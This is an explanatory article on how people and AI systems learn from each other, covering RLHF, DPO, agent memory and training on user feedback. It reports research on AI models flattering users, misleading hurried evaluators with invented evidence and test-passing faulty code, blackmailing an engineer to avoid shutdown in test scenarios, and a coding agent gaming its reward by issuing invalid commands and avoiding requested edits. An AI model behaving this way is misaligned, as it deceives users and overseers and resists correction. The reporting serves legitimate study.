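# Mutual learning between people and AI systems: what each learns from the other, and how errors spread

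## What counts as learning between people and AI

In mutual learning between people and artificial intelligence (AI), a person and an AI system each change what they can do or believe as a result of interacting. Researchers in education, robotics, human–computer interaction and machine learning study parts of this process, often under different names.

Learning can happen in three ways. People teach AI systems by writing the text the systems learn from and by judging their answers. AI systems teach people as tutors, advisers and assistants. AI systems also teach other AI systems, because developers now train many of them partly on text that earlier systems produced. Most of the systems discussed here are language models, the programs that produce the text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Learning in a language model is different from learning in a person, and using the same word for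 both causes much confusion in this field.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights store what the model has learned in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that the weights start out random. Developers then run enormous quantities of text through the network. The network predicts each next word from the words before it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Most of the text comes from people, nearly all of whom wrote it for reasons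 other than training AI.

Pretraining produces a base model that is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They show the model examples of good responses and train it to produce similar ones. They also ask people to rank several answers to the same question, and use the rankings to build a reward model, a second model that scores answers as people would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of raters among the method's limits. For mathematics and computer code, the reward can also come from a program, which can often check whether an answer is right. These checks provide information about correctness, whereas rankings provide information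 about what the raters preferred.

Models also contribute to this training. Developers use synthetic data, meaning training data that a model produced, and distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of its model Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public information from the internet, other datasets and synthetic data from other models. The mix may also include feedback, bug reports and other data that users have agreed to share. So one model can learn from the general public, its own users and other models. Outsiders can rarely tell how much it learned from each, because developers disclose little about their data.

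### Weights, memory and context

Suppose a user tells an assistant that her firm writes dates with the day first. Three quite different things could follow.

The assistant could write dates that way for the rest of the conversation, because her remark is now part of the context, the text that the model receives as input whenever it produces an answer. The weights do not change, and a new conversation starts without the remark. Alternatively, the software around the model could save a note and insert it into later conversations, which is called memory. This lasts as long as the note is stored and the software retrieves it. Or the developer could train the model on records of conversations like hers, which changes the weights. That change lasts until later training undoes it, and it reaches everyone who uses the model, including people whose firms put the month first.

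A single person's correction therefore usually fits better in memory than in the model's weights. One set of weights serves millions of users and has no means of telling them apart, as the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) adds that people can inspect memory, edit it and hand it to another agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with some independence), whereas a change in the weights belongs to one particular model. It also calculates that if a system saves a note for every problem it meets and supplies all the notes each time, the text the model must process for one question grows in proportion to the number of past problems. Retrieving a limited number of notes keeps the length constant, but the system then depends on retrieving the right ones, and a large store can fill up with errors and irrelevant notes. *Task-Specific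 Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that saves a repair rule after fixing bugs at the boundaries of a range. The rule later turns up in the agent's instructions for problems about ordering, where it may not fit.

Whether any of this counts as learning is disputed. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that it does not, because the notes accumulate but the same frozen model reads them in every session, and any ability they provide depends on having them available. A result from *Learning on the Job* (2026) supports the other side. Its experiments gave agents with frozen weights an external memory of corrections and of verdicts on their past work. With Mistral Large, the single-attempt success rate rose to 2.6 times that of a baseline that could only retrieve from a fixed collection. The agents also solved 22 of 84 tasks that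 they had previously failed.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The agent, meaning the model together with its store, gained abilities that the model alone did not, and it would lose them if the store were removed. Anyone who claims that "the AI learned" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the agent or the model.

### People with the AI and without it

A similar problem arises when a person works with an AI assistant. Her results may improve a great deal without her learning anything, because the improvement comes entirely from the assistant.

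Psychologists distinguish performance, which can be observed during practice, from learning, which is a relatively lasting change in knowledge or skill. *Learning versus performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed decades of work showing that performance in training is often an unreliable guide to learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to students who use tools such as ChatGPT, and holds that students show learning when they can retain a skill and transfer it to new problems independently. It gives the example of a student who crams the night before an exam, does well, and cannot use the material a month later. Finding out whether a person has learned from working with an AI requires testing what they can do without it afterward.

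An invented example shows how much students' scores with an AI assistant can differ from their later scores without it. Eighty students take a twenty-question algebra test and average 10 right. Half then practise for a month with an AI assistant, and half practise alone. On the practice problems, students with the assistant average 17 out of 20 and the others 12. A week after practice ends, everyone takes a new test of the same difficulty without the assistant. Those who practised alone average 13, and those who practised with the assistant average 9. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would conclude that the assistant had greatly improved students' algebra, even though their average without it fell from 10 to 9.

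*Generativism* (2026), a paper on theories of learning, cites a real result like this, in which students who had practised with AI scored 17 percent worse on an unassisted exam than students who had practised without it. Other results are quite different, for reasons best discussed with the evidence on tutoring.

An unassisted test measures what a person can do alone. This matters because the assistant is sometimes wrong, and a person who can no longer do the task alone is badly placed to notice. The test may still seem artificial, since people normally use the assistant, just as they use calculators for arithmetic. An assistant that is always available might count as part of a person's ability. For some purposes that is right, and an employer who cares only about finished work can reasonably measure the finished work. But deciding which abilities are worth having doesn't settle the factual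 question of who acquired the skill.

Research on education has often failed to separate the two measures. A well-known meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled experiments on ChatGPT and found that it raised students' academic performance by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect. *The Wrong Test* (2026), an essay on measuring learning, reports that of the 51 studies behind this estimate, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, only nine clearly prohibited it, and 33 did not report whether students used it. For most of these studies, it is therefore unclear whether the scores reflect what students could do themselves or the help they got from ChatGPT.

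### Loops, and what "mutual" requires

Two or more of these routes can join to form a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the people or the data it later learns from. For example, if a model often uses a certain phrase, people who use the model may pick it up, and their writing may then enter the training data of the next model. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), a review of 50 works, describes research on such co-evolution, in which people and AI shape each other through the data that their interaction generates. A loop can also form without people, when models train on the output of earlier models. Over generations, this can lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety.

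Learning is mutual when both sides change because of the exchange. A radiologist and a diagnostic model might both improve over a year, she from her cases and the model from another hospital's data, without learning from each other. Responding to each other is not enough either. *Socioduality* (2026), a theoretical paper on human–AI interaction, notes that a user may accept an answer, reject it or rephrase the question, so that one party's response shapes the other's next move, without lasting learning on either side. Most conversations with a chatbot are probably like this. The person may learn something, but the model retains nothing unless someone saves the conversation or trains on it.

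Published definitions tend to be looser. Wang and Chen (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Mutual Learning*, define it as the process in which humans and AI agents "preserve, exchange, and improve knowledge during human-AI collaboration". They break it into four steps:

1. Researchers draw out what human experts know, for instance through interviews or by observing them at work.
2. Engineers build that knowledge into the structure of an AI model or into constraints on its training.
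3. Methods for explaining AI decisions extract what the model has found in the data.
4. People receive those findings in a form they can understand and use.

One of Wang and Chen's examples is a network for predicting dangerously low blood pressure during surgery. Its designers structured it according to an anaesthesiologist's knowledge, then trained it on surgical data, which refined that knowledge. Wang and Chen admit that passing knowledge from the model back to people is the weak part, because a model's output often does not fit the way people organise what they know, and how to make good use of it remains unclear. Their paper is a position paper that proposes research. In an older framework, *Human-AI Co-Learning for Data-Driven AI*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2019) call for mutual understanding, mutual benefit and mutual growth. Only growth clearly requires learning, since two parties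 can benefit from each other without learning anything.

Researchers use the terms for this kind of learning somewhat inconsistently. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024), a survey of the field, found that "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" are sometimes used interchangeably, and that "co-" can stand for "collaborative" or "mutual". Among 77 papers, 26 dealt with mutual adaptation, 19 with co-adaptation, 17 with co-learning, 13 with mutual learning and nine with co-evolution. Some of this work covered learning or adaptation in only one direction. In one case, "mutual" adaptation meant that a prosthetic hand recognised its wearer's patterns of movement.

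Kumar and colleagues classed 69 of 82 papers as two-way (their totals vary between 77 and 82), but they had searched specifically for papers on two-way adaptation. Moghaddam and Alipour searched more broadly and found mutual adaptation in seven of 50 works. In 23 of the others neither side adapted, in twelve only the people did, and in eight only the AI did. The lower figure, seven in 50, is the better guide to how often research on human–AI collaboration looks at change on both sides. Only eleven of the 50 works followed people and AI beyond a single episode.

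### How to tell whether anyone learned

A claim that a person or a system learned something from the other has to survive three checks.

Evidence of learning needs a comparison group. People improve with practice whatever tool they use, and in the algebra example the students who worked alone gained three points. Had the assisted students ended on 12, they would have gained two, and anyone studying only them would have credited the AI with an improvement when it had held them back. The groups must also be alike in everything else. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the experiments behind the Deng meta-analysis and behind a similar one that its journal retracted in April 2026. It checked whether students with and without ChatGPT had received the same teaching methods, the same time and the same practice with the kind of test that followed. Often they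 had not, or the papers gave too little information to tell, so when a study favoured ChatGPT, something else could frequently have been the cause. The equivalent comparison is easier to arrange for an AI system, because the same model can be run on the same tasks without the new training or the new notes.

Learning has to be measured after the interaction, without the help it provided. A person should take an unassisted test, preferably after a delay. A model should get new problems in a fresh conversation, so that information left in its context isn't mistaken for learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested people this way in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They randomly assigned undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, under supervision, and tested everyone unaided straight afterwards and again a week later. Students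 with access to AI scored higher on the first test and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The delayed test was needed to show that the advantage lasted among those who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

Finally, somebody has to check the result against the truth. A person and an AI that agree more with every round may be converging on a mistake, so agreement, though easy to record, can't replace this check. Moghaddam and Alipour report that explanations attached to AI advice do more to make people accept it than to make the pair better than its stronger member alone. People's judgments of their own performance are also unreliable. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people who used AI on tests of logical reasoning scored higher than people working alone but consistently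 overestimated how well they had done. Where there is no correct answer to check against, as in matters of taste, a study can show that someone's views changed but not that they improved.

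## How models learn from human judgments and examples

To turn a base model into an assistant, developers first train it on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People then compare the model's own answers, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons and use its scores to train the assistant further through reinforcement learning. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an influential early example, InstructGPT, which is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.

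An example answer gives a model something to copy but doesn't show which of its own habits are bad. People expose those habits when they compare answers the model wrote. Comparisons are also usually cheaper to collect, since reading two answers takes less time than writing a good one.

### From comparisons to a score

A comparison records only which of two answers a judge liked better, whereas reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Most developers get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

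P(a judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its weights until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. If a proportion P of judges prefer A, inverting σ gives the gap in scores as the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

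This lets us calculate the effect of mistaken labels. If 90 percent of careful judges prefer A, the gap is about 2.2. If tiredness and stray clicks then reverse one label in five at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of the comparisons. The gap shrinks to about 1.05, but the reward model still scores A higher. Random errors can't change which answer scores higher as long as they reverse fewer than half the labels, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more reliable.

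Collecting more labels from similar judges does not correct the errors they share. If 60 percent of judges prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, because nothing in the data shows that the majority was mistaken.

### Training against the score

A model that pursued the reward alone could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual form of this trade-off, in which training maximises the average reward minus a multiple, here called β, of the distance between the new model's probabilities and the old ones. The ideal solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

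π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. A small β means a weak penalty and a strong push towards high scores.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses this solution to do without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula shows that an answer's reward equals β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π is the trained model, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The constant cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss, a quantity for training to reduce, for each pair in which a judge preferred A to B:

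loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ] ).

Reducing the DPO loss makes the preferred response, A, more probable relative to B than it was under the starting model. *InstructionCP* (2024) notes in a summary of such methods that DPO still builds its loss from the Bradley–Terry model. DPO therefore learns from the same labels and is also vulnerable to mistakes that labelers share.

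The effect of those mistakes depends heavily on β. Suppose a starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers. With β at 1, the ideal trained model reproduces the judges' proportions, so the labels with random errors lead it to choose A 74 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, it chooses A 89 percent of the time, which is close to what it would have learned from the careful judges. But a lower β also strengthens errors that most judges share, so the model can make a mistake more often than the people it learned from, which is called bias amplification. For example, if 60 percent of judges prefer a wrong answer and β is 0.2, the trained model gives that answer 88 percent of the time.

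Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this result for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. On a given question, training makes agreement more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than correcting answers do, where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger optimization pressure. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards may outweigh everything else, so the average reward can be a poor guide to whether agreement will increase. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested. As a remedy, they derive a penalty for agreement, subtracted from the reward, that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising.

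The effect of shared errors also depends on what the model knew before training, and most of the harm occurs where it was unsure. In the example above, a model that originally gave the wrong answer once in a thousand times would still give it less than once in a hundred after training.

### Evidence that the method works

The InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in their fine-tuning on human data, so comparing the two shows the effect of that fine-tuning. According to the labellers, the tuned models gave more appropriate answers and followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. This is good evidence that a model can learn what labellers want, but weaker evidence that the answers became more accurate, because the people judging the results were similar to those who had supplied the preferences.

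Tests that don't rely on human impressions provide better evidence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks measured the results. The best methods reduced the targeted failures significantly while largely preserving general ability. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, to audits made up of longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, developed less effective methods. These results concern further training in general, which includes learning from human preferences, and they cover only failures that people already knew how to measure.

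### A taste for agreement

Human judges tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. The model correctly predicted 71.3 percent of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion weights. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. The preference for agreement was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chances by more than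 about six percentage points.

The assistants were much more agreeable than the raters' modest preference for agreement would suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested five, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, by replying to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2. The evidence is mixed on whether RLHF amplified the raters' preference. OpenAI partly blamed users' approval ratings for the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025, but when Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

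A newer study suggests that raters are only part of the explanation. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five lineages, covering every training stage they could obtain. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how the probabilities of the lettered answers changed. Every base model shifted towards the suggested answer, and did so more when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. The base models had learned this deference in pretraining, before anyone had rated their answers.

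The three base models that could be tested mostly kept a correct answer when the user doubted it without offering a reason or an alternative. All the versions with further training gave in more often. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. In the Tülu 3 models, the tendency to give in was worst after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO, which trains on preference data, then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 models, it increased at every stage. So example answers can teach a model to give in, and preference data can make the problem better or worse. Yao and colleagues could not identify which part of the training was responsible.

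Their study also shows why counting changed answers can be misleading. Suppose a base model favours the correct answer by 2 points of log-odds, and a user's suggestion of a wrong answer shifts the log-odds by 3 points towards that answer, so the model switches. If further training raises the correct answer's lead to 8, the same suggestion no longer changes the answer, even though it shifts the log-odds just as much. In the models tested, further training multiplied the typical lead by between two and twenty. A model like this may look less sycophantic when it only favours its original answers more strongly, which also makes its wrong answers harder to correct. The experiments mainly used small models that answered with a single letter, so models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

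It is also unclear what counts as sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that research on the subject does not evaluate how people perceive the models' answers. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may want the model to hold firm or to think again, and a count of changed answers doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### When wrong answers become more convincing

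Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers that people could not easily judge. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced an answer.

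For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One had learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots, and the other from people's verdicts on this kind of argument. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated one by rewarding programs that passed the two simplest tests available. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

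| Task and reward | Change in approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

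The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the second, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they had not become careless.

The trained models had become better at producing errors that people miss. On the reading task, they invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote while failing others. A detection method that examines a model's internal activity had picked out deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than chance on these programs.

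When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach the task, as long as the reward measured correctness. With the other rewards, the models learned to satisfy a hurried judge, which is a case of reward hacking.

The judges had only three minutes to check a claim against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they might have caught more errors with more time. The models were also small, with about seven billion weights. Evidence about current systems is less controlled. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups sometimes convinced a reviewer that they had accomplished something they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. These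 are one researcher's observations, and they don't establish that training on human judgments caused the behaviour, but they resemble what Wen and colleagues found.

### How far a lesson carries

People can judge only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet, so the value of their teaching depends on how the model behaves in the rest. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which good behaviour in chat did not carry over to other situations. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had learned to behave well mostly from human feedback on chat conversations, and this had been sufficient for chat. But in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents with access to tools, they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

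The obvious remedy was to train on cases like the test, so the researchers used Claude to generate about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on these only reduced misbehaviour from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model could barely recognise good conduct in such a setting, a weakness that a reward model can share with the assistant it is meant to correct.

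Changing how the answers were written helped much more. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude extra instructions while it generated the transcripts, which led it to discuss its values and reasons openly, and then removed the instructions before training. Misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with a larger set of 85 million tokens. They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, which were less like the test. Three million tokens of these reduced misbehaviour as much as the 85 million had.

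Training on the advice conversations also led to better results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, while training on test-like cases had less effect outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. The blackmail test alone would therefore have led a developer to think the problem was solved.

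Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than only showing it the action. Claude wrote the advice conversations guided by its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, then revised each answer to fit that document more closely. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent. The evidence favours the conclusion but does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the revision may have improved more than the reasoning in the answers.

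Others at Anthropic are less optimistic about how widely such lessons apply. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training (training for good conduct) often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general observation from people who investigate such failures, and it fits the first half of Kutasov and colleagues' results well. Kutasov and colleagues' later results suggest that the choice of training material makes a large difference, at least on the tests they used.

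Anthropic's and OpenAI's results on training with documents disagree more directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic likewise reported in May 2026 that models generalise better from alignment training if they first learn the content of the document that specifies their behaviour. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of documents about misbehaving AIs tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. Whether the documents portrayed good or bad behaviour made little difference in realistic chat and agent tests.

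The models and documents differed, so there may be several explanations. One likely factor is that the later reinforcement learning in Kutasov and colleagues' persistence experiment also aimed at harmless behaviour, so it reinforced the lesson it was meant to test. It is less clear whether the lesson would survive long training on unrelated work, such as programming. They explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its later training encouraged it.

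## How deployed models learn from their users

Users can teach a deployed model if its developer trains an updated version on records of how they responded to the current one. These records cost much less than paid raters' judgments, and they come from people with real tasks, who often know better than a rater whether an answer was useful. But most users aren't trying to teach the model anything when they respond.

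### What each kind of response measures

The simplest signal is a rating, usually a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button below the answer. It measures whether the user felt pleased or annoyed enough to click. It doesn't record why, and users often click before they can find out whether the answer was right.

Accepting or rejecting a suggestion is part of the work itself, so it produces far more data. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor turns programmers' decisions into a reward. Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 percent chance of accepting it. The developers can then give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one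 and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated but follows the same idea. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

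A programmer may accept code that a model suggests, find that it doesn't work and delete it an hour later. The model's developers can catch this by checking whether the edit is still in the codebase after a while. Survival is better evidence of an edit's quality than acceptance, but an edit can survive because nobody has noticed its bug.

Follow-up messages contain the most information because users can explain in them what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 percent of messages, users tried again with feedback, such as a reminder that the essay should have been longer. In another 4.8 percent, they repeated a request without adding anything, and in only 1.25 percent did they express satisfaction. The rest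 were first requests and new requests. Silence is hard to interpret because satisfied users usually leave without comment, and so do users who have given up. The 26.5 percent also includes messages that may not be complaints. In one of the study's examples, a user asks about the meaning of hoods in a fictional world and then asks how its different social classes see them, which could be curiosity.

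In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much these follow-ups help. They had models revise 1,000 answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of revisions that dealt with the user's point from 70 to 89 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 26 to 53 percent for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. An AI judge scored the revisions, but it agreed only weakly with a human annotator on these conversations. The two agreed well in a more controlled test, in which the researchers had planted the errors themselves. In that test, feedback raised the success rate from 86 to 96 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43 to 78 percent for Qwen3-8B.

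Only about half of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, if a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction applies only to that user.

### Training on conversations

Jin and colleagues turned WildChat into preference data in two ways. The first method uses messages in which users repeat a request and give feedback on the answer. A model rewrites the unsatisfactory answer using that feedback, and the rewrite is paired with the original as the preferred answer. The second method also covers requests where the user gave no useful feedback. The model writes 64 answers, a reward model scores them using a profile of the user, and the best and worst answers form the pair. An AI writes the profile by summarising the user's past messages in up to five points, such as a liking for statistics. Both methods then train the model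 on the pairs with DPO. The profile is part of the input, so the model learns to adapt its answers to different users.

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. To test it, they asked OpenAI's o3 whether a given user would prefer the model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. Llama won 32.5 percent of these comparisons before training, 52.0 percent after training on the guided rewrites and 51.3 percent after training with the profile-based rewards. Most of the improvement did not require the users' feedback. Training the model on new answers it wrote without seeing the feedback or its own earlier answer still raised the win rate to 46.3 percent.

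Guided rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. Jin and colleagues simulated the users in this experiment. They took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and generated comments saying that a particular step seemed to contain an error. Real users would often miss the error or object to a correct step. The experiment shows that a model can learn from accurate hints, even ones that don't include the right answer, but it didn't test whether ordinary users provide such hints.

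The data also came from a fixed archive of conversations, so no user's reaction to the trained model fed into further training. The users had been replying to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so some of the feedback may not fit the answer it is attached to. Filtering out poor prompts and rewrites increased the gain on the user-based test from 2.5 points to 23.4.

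*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on users' replies without rewrites or reward models. The method calculates the probability of each word in the model's original answer, then recalculates it with the user's next message added to the input. Training makes a word more likely if the message raised its probability and less likely if the message lowered it. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and objects. Given the objection, "yes" remains probable but the words after it do not, so the model learns to leave them out. After training on 14,000 conversations, Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 percent, and its other scores rose slightly. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Kleine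 Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises whatever the user is trying to get. That is desirable only if what the user wants is also good for them.

### Live training at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to the current version. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training method is designed for data produced by the same model that is being trained, and old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

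Cursor ran an A/B test of the results, giving some users the new version and others the old one. With the new version, Composer's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3 percent faster. Cursor published these figures about its own product without sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways of getting a better score without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any record in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of the model's edits, and a response with no edit received no penalty. Composer started asking clarifying questions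 in place of risky edits, and the share of responses containing an edit fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. A zero reward for doing nothing had been useful in Tab, where it taught the model to hold back weak suggestions, but it taught Composer to avoid work that people had asked it to do.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to hide, because users who are trying to get something done will object. This is plausible for code, since programmers soon notice when an agent keeps asking questions. But Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring the model's behaviour, and the argument is weaker when users can't tell that something has gone wrong.

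### Thanks for a failure

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions that may be misleading. Small models attempted 30 simulated tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge accepted as successful. In an online shop, models trained on the true outcomes rose from 13 to about 62 points out of 100 within a week. In other runs, a second AI judged success from the simulated shoppers' reactions. Some shoppers who got nothing thanked the assistant warmly for trying and left, and the second AI took this for praise. Three of the five models in that experiment trained on one to three of these failures on the first night, dropped to between 0 and 3 points and never recovered.

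A stricter version of the second AI first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0 percent of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, down from 15.8 percent, but it also recognised only 59 percent of plain acceptances, down from 70. Four of five models then stayed near the top score for two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 points by day 60. They had been learning from only about two successes a day, though Kongsilp could not establish that this caused the decline.

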